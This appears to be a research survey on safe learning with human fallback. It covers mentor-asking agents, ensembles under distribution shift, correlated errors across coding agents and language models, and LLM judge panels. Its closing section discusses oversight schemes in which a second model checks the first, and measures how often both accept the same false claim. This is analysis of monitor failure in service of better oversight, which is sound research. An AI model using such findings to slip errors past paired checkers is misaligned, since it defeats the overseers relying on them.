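Most learning theory assumes that an agent can make up for any mistake later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that when some mistakes are permanent, learning by trial and error is hopeless, because an untried action could turn out wonderfully or disastrously and the agent cannot predict which. They and several other theorists therefore give the agent a mentor, usually a person, who can choose or demonstrate an action when asked. Their theorems compare the agent's performance with that of the mentor acting alone, which is the fair comparison for human fallback.

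Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a pessimistic agent that keeps a large set of world-models. Each world-model is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, weighted by how well it has predicted events so far. The agent considers the most probable models that together cover a fixed share of the total weight, such as 95 per cent, and follows the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It defers if the mentor's expected reward under those two models exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

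Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while its chance of asking the mentor for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem shows that, for any event in a broad class that a computer can recognise, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might.

The proof relies on the fact that, for any event, there is a world-model identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the false one. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the false model stays in the set it considers, and the worst case for any plan that causes the event is zero reward from then on. A majority vote would not give this protection, because the other models could outvote the one that predicts disaster.

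The guarantee holds only if the agent is extremely cautious. If the false model starts with a millionth of the total weight, the agent must consider models covering 99.999999 per cent of the weight for the theorem to guarantee 99 per cent safety. The agent can also be computed in practice only with very simple sets of models, and the theorem sets no limit on how long the agent will take to match the mentor.

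Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, offer a simpler design with a definite rate of learning. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent expects good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor's behaviour. The agent does about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent's own choices are never the first to cause an event that a sufficiently simple program can recognise.

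The random calls become rarer only slowly. In the proof's schedule, the chance of starting one at step t is t to the power −1/3, and later calls last longer. For an agent that plans about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), the mentor would be in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, and still about 26 per cent around the billionth. A practical version would need a schedule that uses the mentor less, and the proof might not hold for it.

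In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) studied a system that only has to copy a person. The system keeps many models of how the person chooses. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it, and it asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives braking 70 per cent and steering 30, while another gives 50 and 50. The lowest figures are 50 and 30, so the system asks 20 per cent of the time. If one model gives 90 and 10 and the other gives 10 and 90, the lowest figures are 10 and 10, so it asks 80 per cent of the time.

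Cohen and colleagues prove that if the person's true way of choosing is among the models, it will probably stay among the leading ones, and requests to the person will become steadily rarer. They also prove that an event that would be very unlikely if the person were always in charge remains unlikely with the learner. This matters most for disasters, because the theorem holds however bad the event is.

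They illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The learner starts with about half a million models of the agent's choices. They ran it 20 times for 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involve a recommendation. It asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker. If all the models start with equal weight, it limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but that sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the learner asked at every step.

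Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that sees an input at each step and either acts or, when the input is unfamiliar, asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the goal is to avoid catastrophe over the whole run almost as reliably as the mentor would. Their approach doesn't use large sets of world-models, which are hard to compute with.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, an agent cannot avoid catastrophe if it asks a mentor for help on only a vanishing share of steps. In their example, the possible inputs fall into many small regions, and the safe action in each is unrelated to the safe action in the others. The agent never asks about most regions, so it has to guess there. Each guess carries a small risk, but the risks accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

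Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and similar inputs must call for similar actions: if the agent uses the mentor's action for an old input x′ on a new input x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. The agent follows whichever candidate policies have agreed best with the mentor, but asks the mentor if the proposed action has no precedent at a nearby input. Following these policies limits the number of mistakes, and asking when there is no nearby precedent limits the danger of each one. As the run gets longer, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks fall towards zero.

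In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments where some actions cannot be undone. They compare the agent's performance over the whole run with how the mentor would have performed from the same start, so an agent that ruins its prospects at the first step scores badly even if it then does as well as it still can.

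The weakness is the number of requests. If n numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of steps with a request falls only as T to the power −1/(2n + 2). The table shows this rate without constants and slower-growing terms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a request in a run of a million | Increase in run length needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
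| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 10 | 53% | About 4 million times |
| 100 | 93% | About 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

A camera image contains millions of numbers, although a good summary might need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on constantly asking for help when n, the number of input dimensions, is large. They suggest that starting with existing data could help considerably.

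### Which assumptions a shift breaks

The first assumption is that the truth is among the models. A shift need not violate this assumption if the set of models is as broad as Cohen and Hutter allow, because some of them predict that the world will change. But no real system can compute with such a set. None of five waste classifiers trained on the same pictures recognises e-cigarettes, and more pessimism across the five won't change that. Cohen and colleagues concede that in many real settings no model will match the person exactly. In their travel example, each client's tastes stay the same in all half a million models. If a client became vegetarian after a few thousand steps, every model would be wrong, but the leading ones would largely agree by then, so the learner would seldom ask for help.

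The second assumption is that the mentor is safe. Ebtekar and Cohen's mentors must know one safe action but need not recognise every dangerous one. All the guarantees are still relative to the mentor, so if a shift confuses the mentor too, an agent that copies the mentor's fatal mistake still satisfies the theorem. The theorems also assume that the agent can wait for the mentor's answer before anything else happens, which is unrealistic in an emergency.

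The third assumption, that similar inputs call for similar actions, holds up well under some covariate shifts. Plaut and colleagues even allow an adversary to choose the inputs, as long as the mentor's policy class is simple enough, because the agent asks about anything far from its past experience. The method fails under concept shift because the theory assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed. When diagnostic criteria change, the agent finds the mentor's old answer for a similar patient and uses it without asking.

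Whether an input from a new class looks unfamiliar depends on how the system measures similarity. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which are close together if only size counts. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure would have to place them far apart. Similarly, the pink e-cigarette is close to a felt-tip pen in a camera image but not in weight. Plaut and colleagues admit that their method in effect requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The theorem therefore leaves open how a system can recognise when to ask, which is the main problem for human fallback.

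In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor to ask. It can either act or abstain, and abstaining is always safe but teaches it nothing. Their algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones that a mistake would be tolerable, and under certain conditions its average regret falls to zero. But they prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every input is far from familiar ones. Acting on such inputs might always be beneficial or might be disastrous, and the agent can find out which only by acting. It can therefore rule out disaster only by abstaining every time, which means giving up any benefit.

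## Benchmark tests of neural-network ensembles on shifted data

### How the tests work

Researchers measure the effect of a distribution shift by training a model on one dataset, then testing it on held-out examples from the same source and on data that differ in a known way. Both test sets include the correct answers, so researchers can measure how far accuracy falls and whether the model's confidence falls with it, which the operators of a working system usually can't do.

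Many of these tests use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. The easiest way to create a shift is to have software add blur, fog or noise to the test images, usually at five levels of severity. The CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 test sets instead contain new images collected by the original procedure, and even this small change lowers the accuracy of existing models. Other tests use natural shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. A test may also use images that belong to none of the known classes, such as house numbers for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Because no known class is correct for these images, researchers check only whether the model's uncertainty rises.

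Corrupted images are convenient for testing because researchers can control the severity of the corruption. But Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that findings from synthetic shifts don't always hold for realistic ones.

### Early results

In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed deep ensembles as a simple way to improve neural networks' uncertainty estimates, and reported good calibration. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with several other methods on 80 corrupted versions of each image test set. One of these methods was temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on unshifted data. Another was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random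 parts switched off and averages the results.

The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points. A quarter of the corrupted test sets gave errors above the upper-quartile figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
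| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The advantage of ensembles is clearest under heavy corruption, where temperature scaling loses much of its value because its constant comes from familiar data. Ensembles also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images and did best on newsgroup posts mixed with unfamiliar text. Ovadia and colleagues found that adding networks, up to 50, continued to improve results, but the gains shrank after about five.

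Other methods did better than ensembles in some tests. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a probability distribution over the network's weights did better, although it was hard to train on larger problems. On advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once random values had replaced more than 60 per cent of the categorical entries.

Ensembles were the best of the methods tested but were still unreliable. In a test on bacterial DNA, Ovadia and colleagues mixed sequences from 10 known classes with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Fewer than 65 per cent of the answers the ensemble gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were right.

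### Ensembles against equally accurate single models

These comparisons did not show whether ensembles resist shift in some special way or are simply better models. Abe and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 137 existing CIFAR-10 models, covering 32 designs, and 78 existing ImageNet models. They also trained ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five copies of each, and formed ensembles from four of the five copies.

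Researchers plotted each model's error on familiar data against its error on shifted data. Single models fall close to a line on this plot, so a model's accuracy on familiar data largely predicts its accuracy after the shift. A method has "effective robustness" if it does better on shifted data than the line predicts. For example, if single models with 90 per cent accuracy on familiar images have 70 per cent on shifted ones, those with 92 per cent on familiar images might have 73 per cent on shifted ones. An ensemble that raises accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent on familiar images and from 70 to 73 per cent on shifted ones then has no effective robustness, because it does only as well after the shift as a single model with the same accuracy on familiar images.

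The ensembles fell on the same line as the single models. When Abe and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1 per cent. They also found that ensembles had no advantage in Brier score or calibration over single models that did equally well on familiar data. They then built ensembles of mixed designs by sorting the existing models into groups of similar accuracy and drawing four at random from each group. These more varied ensembles showed no effective robustness either.

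One comparison suggests that ensembles and larger networks improve predictions on the same images. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a common image classifier, with one larger network that had nearly the same Brier score on both familiar and shifted images. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on the shifted images of CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles.

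This doesn't show that a developer with a fixed budget should choose a larger network over an ensemble, because Abe and colleagues matched the options by performance rather than cost. They also concede that training a single network to perform as well as an ensemble isn't always straightforward. For example, the networks that Ovadia and colleagues widened did no better under medium or heavy shift. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a dependable way to improve a model, but they dispute that having several members gives protection that one better model could not.

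### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement among an ensemble's members might show when to call a person, even if ensembles are not especially accurate after a shift. The usual argument is that training makes the members agree on familiar inputs but leaves them free to differ on unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues confirmed that disagreement rises on shifted images, then asked whether it provides any information beyond the uncertainty of the individual members.

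They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. With this measure,

ensemble's uncertainty = members' average uncertainty + variance of their predictions.

Suppose one member assigns a probability of 90 per cent to cat and 10 per cent to dog, and another does the reverse. Each has an uncertainty of 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Their average prediction is 50 per cent for each animal, which has an uncertainty of 0.50, so the remaining 0.32 comes from their disagreement.

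Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the ensemble members had the same average uncertainty. Disagreement among the members was nearly identical on the two sets. Across designs and datasets, the differences were only a few per cent or were not statistically significant, which suggests that disagreement was not a separate sign of shift. It had risen after the shift because individual members were uncertain on more images, which a developer could have measured with one model.

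Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested the warning sign directly in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tried to separate familiar images from nine unfamiliar sets, including photographs of other objects, medical images and random noise. The table shows how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image received a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, averaged over the nine sets. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, while the energy score uses the network's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities.

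| Score | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Not possible | 83.5% |
| Entropy, averaged over members | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Energy, averaged over members | 88.6% | 90.2% |

Disagreement among five networks was a worse detector than the entropy of one. On iNaturalist, a set of wildlife and plant photographs, disagreement scored 82.0 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for one network's entropy. Combining disagreement with average entropy gave 88.2 per cent, almost the same as average entropy alone. The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks, since the energy score of a single network did slightly better than the entropy of all five with a fifth of the computation.

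Xia and Bouganis's explanation is that members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident, but unfamiliar images usually make each member spread its probability over many classes. The exception in their tests was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best signal. Its makers chose unfamiliar images that a trained network classifies with confidence. A rule that sends inputs to a human when one model's confidence is low will miss confident errors, and disagreement may catch some of them.

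Results also differ for data with only a few measurements per case. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) trained models on a Californian dataset after removing the cases with extreme values of two important measurements, then tested them on data that included those cases. The deep ensemble's predicted variance rose from 0.011 to 0.417, with disagreement between its members accounting for 95 per cent of the increase, while a single network's rose only to 0.044. The ensemble's mean squared error was only about 0.03, however, so disagreement was a clear warning sign but greatly overestimated the likely error. On a second dataset, about diabetes, disagreement and accuracy both hardly changed.

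### Tests on natural shifts

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. On the image tasks, which included identifying animals at new camera sites and classifying land use in later satellite pictures, ensembles were generally more accurate and better calibrated than single networks. On the animal task, however, two methods that train only one network and use less computation were about as accurate as a deep ensemble.

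Ensembles gave no benefit on two text tasks, in which Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of reviews by new reviewers. They suspect that the copies started so close together that they all reached nearly the same solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because ensemble members also shared a pretrained starting point on the image tasks where ensembles worked. Too little training is an unlikely cause, since one text task involved nearly as many training updates as the animal task. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that model.

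Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight image tasks. The shifts included new scanners for mammograms, different stains on tissue samples, and drawings in place of photographs. They formed ensembles by drawing three trained models at random. These ensembles were better calibrated on shifted data than their members were on average, with every calibration method they tried. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to a task. A further test suggested that pretraining, rather than the models' larger size, improved calibration.

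Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging also gave better calibration on shifted data than averaging first, but worse calibration on familiar data. This is probably because averaging makes predictions less confident, and a temperature fitted afterwards to familiar data partly reverses that effect. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data helped single models under shift but often made ensembles worse.

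The weakness of this evidence is that it compares the ensemble with its average member, which the ensemble always matches or beats on the Brier score. The same isn't guaranteed for the expected calibration error, so the improvement there is a real finding. However, Roschewitz and colleagues did not test whether one larger model that takes the same compute to run would have done as well.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found weaker benefits in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of models for satellite and aerial images. They kept 16 pretrained networks fixed, trained only a final layer for each task, and added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. With clouds added, average accuracy fell from 84 per cent to 34 per cent at the middle severity and 15 per cent at the highest, and almost every model became overconfident.

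Ensembles of five final layers reduced calibration error somewhat at the middle severity, but most of the error remained. Prithvi's ensemble lowered its error by 2.6 points at the middle severity and raised it by 2.7 points at the highest. Temperature scaling did no better. With it, the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images had an average calibration error of about 40 points under medium cloud.

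All five members received the same features from one fixed network, so these were not deep ensembles in the usual sense. If cloud makes the network give a forest the features of a lake, all five members receive those wrong features. The final layers also had little freedom to differ, because training a single layer of this kind has no separate local solutions, and different random starts therefore lead to nearly the same result.

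### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different comparisons. Seligmann and colleagues and Roschewitz and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks like those in the ensemble, and Abe and colleagues agree that ensembles usually do better in that comparison. The finding by Abe and colleagues concerns a single model that already performs as well as the ensemble on familiar data. An ensemble is often a good way to improve the models a developer has, but a better single model might give the same protection.

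Finding that better model may be difficult, however, because performance on familiar data may be a poor guide to performance after the shift. Lehmann and colleagues compared the accuracy ranking of their 16 networks before and after shifts. The rank correlation was 0.39 under medium cloud and 0.05 under medium sensor noise, where 1 means an unchanged order and 0 means no relation. For the calibration ranking, it was 0.07 under medium cloud. A developer cannot reliably pick the best network for such shifts in advance. This could be a reason to combine different networks, but Lehmann and colleagues did not test that kind of ensemble.

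Calibration results also depend on whether the members start out overconfident. An ensemble's confidence in its answer cannot exceed the average confidence of its members in their own answers, because each member gives the ensemble's answer at most the probability it gives its own. Averaging therefore lowers confidence, and it usually raises accuracy. If single networks are overconfident, with 90 per cent confidence and 75 per cent accuracy, an ensemble with 84 per cent confidence and 78 per cent accuracy narrows the gap from 15 points to 6. But the gap would widen from 10 points to 19 if the networks had 75 per cent confidence and 85 per cent accuracy, and their ensemble had 69 per cent confidence and 88 per cent accuracy.

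This fits the results of Seligmann and colleagues, whose ensembles were almost always less overconfident than single networks on the image tasks, but tended to become underconfident when the single networks were already fairly well calibrated. Such underconfidence may matter more for recent models. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent image-network designs were underconfident on familiar ImageNet pictures. On ImageNetV2, the calibration error of these designs fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points because the shift lowered their accuracy towards their confidence, while the error of three older designs rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Hekler and colleagues did not test ensembles, but averaging the raw predictions of underconfident networks would probably make calibration worse on familiar data.

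The last difference between the ensembles is how much their members share. Independently trained image networks gained the most, while final layers on one fixed network gained little and fine-tuned copies of one language model gained nothing. This is a problem because most ways of making an ensemble cheaper make its members share more.

### What ensembles cost

An ensemble of k networks needs k times the computation and storage of one network, and k times the training unless the developer can reuse existing models. The members can run at the same time on separate hardware, so the answer need not take longer. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation to running a model. Monte Carlo dropout needs k runs but stores only one network.

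BatchEnsemble saves storage by giving all members one shared set of weights. In each layer, member i uses the weights

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ),

where W is the shared table of weights, rᵢ and sᵢ are short lists of numbers belonging to that member, and ∘ means multiplying matching entries. In effect, each member rescales the rows and columns of the same table. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks need 5 million weights, while a BatchEnsemble of five needs 1 million plus 5 × 2,000, or 1.01 million. Each member still has to multiply its own inputs by W, but a graphics processor can do this for all members in one batch.

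In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that BatchEnsemble behaved nearly like a single model on their image tests. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruption. The last column measures disagreement between members and equals zero when they all make the same prediction.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Disagreement |
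|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 32.3 | None |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 30.8 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 25.1 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 20.6 | 0.176 |

In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and made almost identical predictions, even on unfamiliar images. In the table, a full ensemble reduced calibration error by about a third but added less than two points of accuracy, and its confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 points.

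Blørstad and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about BatchEnsemble on tabular and time-series data, where it matched deep ensembles and clearly beat dropout. On the shifted Californian data, BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both had a typical error of about 0.18, compared with about 0.54 for dropout and a single network. After the shift, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about a fifth as much as the deep ensemble's, but their disagreement had still risen greatly from almost zero.

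Differences in the type of data or in the training may explain the conflict. Zamyatin and colleagues trained a modest network for 75 passes through the data. The original BatchEnsemble experiments, which gave better results on images, used larger networks and 250 to 375 passes. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from the larger networks. A developer can check a particular BatchEnsemble by measuring how often its members disagree on deliberately shifted data.

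Low-rank adapters apply a similar approach to large pretrained models. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, stored as the product of two narrow matrices. For a layer with a million weights (1,000 × 1,000), a correction of rank 8 needs only 2 × 8 × 1,000 = 16,000 numbers. Each ensemble member is the same model with a different set of corrections. Unlike the final layers that Lehmann and colleagues trained, adapters can change how the model processes an image at many stages, so the members can differ more.

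Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ST-LoRA* to label each pixel in pictures of cauliflowers and sweet peppers. They also reduced training by taking all the members from different points in a single training run. The ensemble was competitive with one made of full networks in accuracy, calibration under shift and detection of unfamiliar images, while using much less storage and running faster. However, the full networks also came from a single training run, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse either ensemble performs than one made of independently trained networks.

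Distillation replaces the ensemble with one network trained to reproduce the ensemble's average predictions. Running this network takes no more computation than running any other network of its size, but developers must still train the ensemble first. A network that learns only the average gives no measure of how much the members disagreed. Developers can also train it to reproduce the spread of predictions, but if they use only familiar inputs, the copy may not match the ensemble after a shift.

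## Experiments with language models, coding agents and reward models

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Designers of redundant software once assumed that programs written by different people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with the others. The program had to use simulated radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depended on 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

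Knight and Leveson accepted a program once it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random tests and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program, counting any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests.

Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

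About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot about 180. The shared faults they examined first all involved programs from both universities, so common teaching was not the obvious cause. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

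Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. They concluded only that a voting system may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, which doesn't mean that voting is useless. Some supporters of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing the work.

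### The repetition with coding agents

Few projects could afford to hire 27 programmers for one task, but AI can now write extra versions cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. It used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million random tests.

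Of the 48 accepted programs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same tests.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an obtuse angle. In that case, the circle through all three points is larger than necessary, so the program can wrongly report that the points don't fit.

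Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures by two-thirds.

| Failures per million tests | Single programs | Voting groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

Voting still helped because most failures were not shared. One bad program failed 10,469 times, which is 56 per cent of all failures across the 48 programs. In a group of three, the other two programs outvoted it on nearly all of those tests.

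Shared failures explain the failures that remained. The published figures fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests. A group of three fails on those tests if at least two of its members are among the 18. This is true of 31.3 per cent of groups, which gives an average of 131 failures per group. On the same pattern, groups of five would still average about 111 failures.

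The average single program is a weak standard of comparison here because the bad program raises the average so much. The other 47 average 173 failures, so discarding the bad program would have achieved most of what voting did. The bad program failed on about 1 per cent of tests, which gave it roughly a 12 per cent chance of passing the 200 acceptance tests. A thousand tests would almost certainly have exposed it, but they would often have missed the shared mistake, since a program that fails on 419 tests in a million has a 66 per cent chance of passing a thousand.

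Calling a person whenever the three programs disagreed could have caught many of the remaining failures. In about 85 per cent of the groups that fail on the 419 tests, two programs are wrong and the third is right, so the disagreement would have flagged the error. In the other 15 per cent, all three programs are wrong.

Both experiments used random inputs throughout, so neither measured the effect of a distribution shift. But if the radar began to pick up more points in flat triangles, all 18 programs would fail more often at the same time.

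### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among the wrong options. In a larger dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some agreement above chance is to be expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but the reason models choose the same wrong option doesn't affect the result of a vote.

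Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same underlying design. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This limits the benefit of using more accurate models in an ensemble, because they make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer uses a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. With language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of this agreement is appropriate, because good employers should all reject an unqualified applicant. But an applicant whom one model misjudges is less likely to get an interview elsewhere than if the models'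 errors were independent.

### Panels against the best single model

Developers increasingly use panels of language models to grade the work of other models. Kohli tested a panel of nine, from seven developers, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the better explanation of a short story. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. In a fourth test, the judges picked the better of two chatbot responses. In each test, the nine judges' votes were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

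*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and took a majority vote. The table shows accuracy in both studies.

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, first dataset | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relations between sentences, second dataset | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
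| Choosing an explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Comparing chatbot responses | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The vote on Colombian law scored about 10 points higher than the average member and 6 points lower than the best. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Voting doesn't require the developer to know which model is best. Finding that out takes questions with known answers, and the best model on one set of questions may not be the best on another. But a developer who knew the best model in these tests would have got better results by running it alone, at a fraction of the cost.

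Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges. The methods that consistently helped closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Choosing one judge from each developer didn't help, and the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering increased the correlation.

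Unanimity was also weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed. On the first dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. If a person had handled every item on which the judges disagreed, the system would have had a coverage of 32 per cent and a selective risk of 9.1 per cent. The person would have seen about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have had to review more than two-thirds of the items.

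Chen studied a larger and newer pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent. Some of the 17 may also be due to faults in the test. A wrong answer key would look like a common-mode failure, and Chen warns that the automatic grader can misread answers. All 18 models tested on hard programming problems failed the same 5 of 63.

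The best model solved 83.6 per cent of the mathematics problems, and a perfect router could have gained about 11 percentage points. When Chen trained routers on an easier mix of questions with 15 models, the best router raised accuracy only from 90.1 to 90.6 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Chen also used a language model as a router, and it sent every question to the model that was best overall.

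Voting among models of unequal accuracy gave worse results than using the best model alone. Across all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, the vote was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points less accurate on the harder ones.

Chen found that groups of different models with similar accuracy did better than repeated answers from the single best model. Both sides used three answers, which makes this a fairer test than most, and the mixed groups were about 2.7 points more accurate on average. The error correlation was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On a set of mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the gain fell to 2 points and was not statistically significant.

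### Pairs of models that check each other

Many oversight schemes use a second model to check the first, and call a person only if the two disagree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often both models in such a pair accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

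p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

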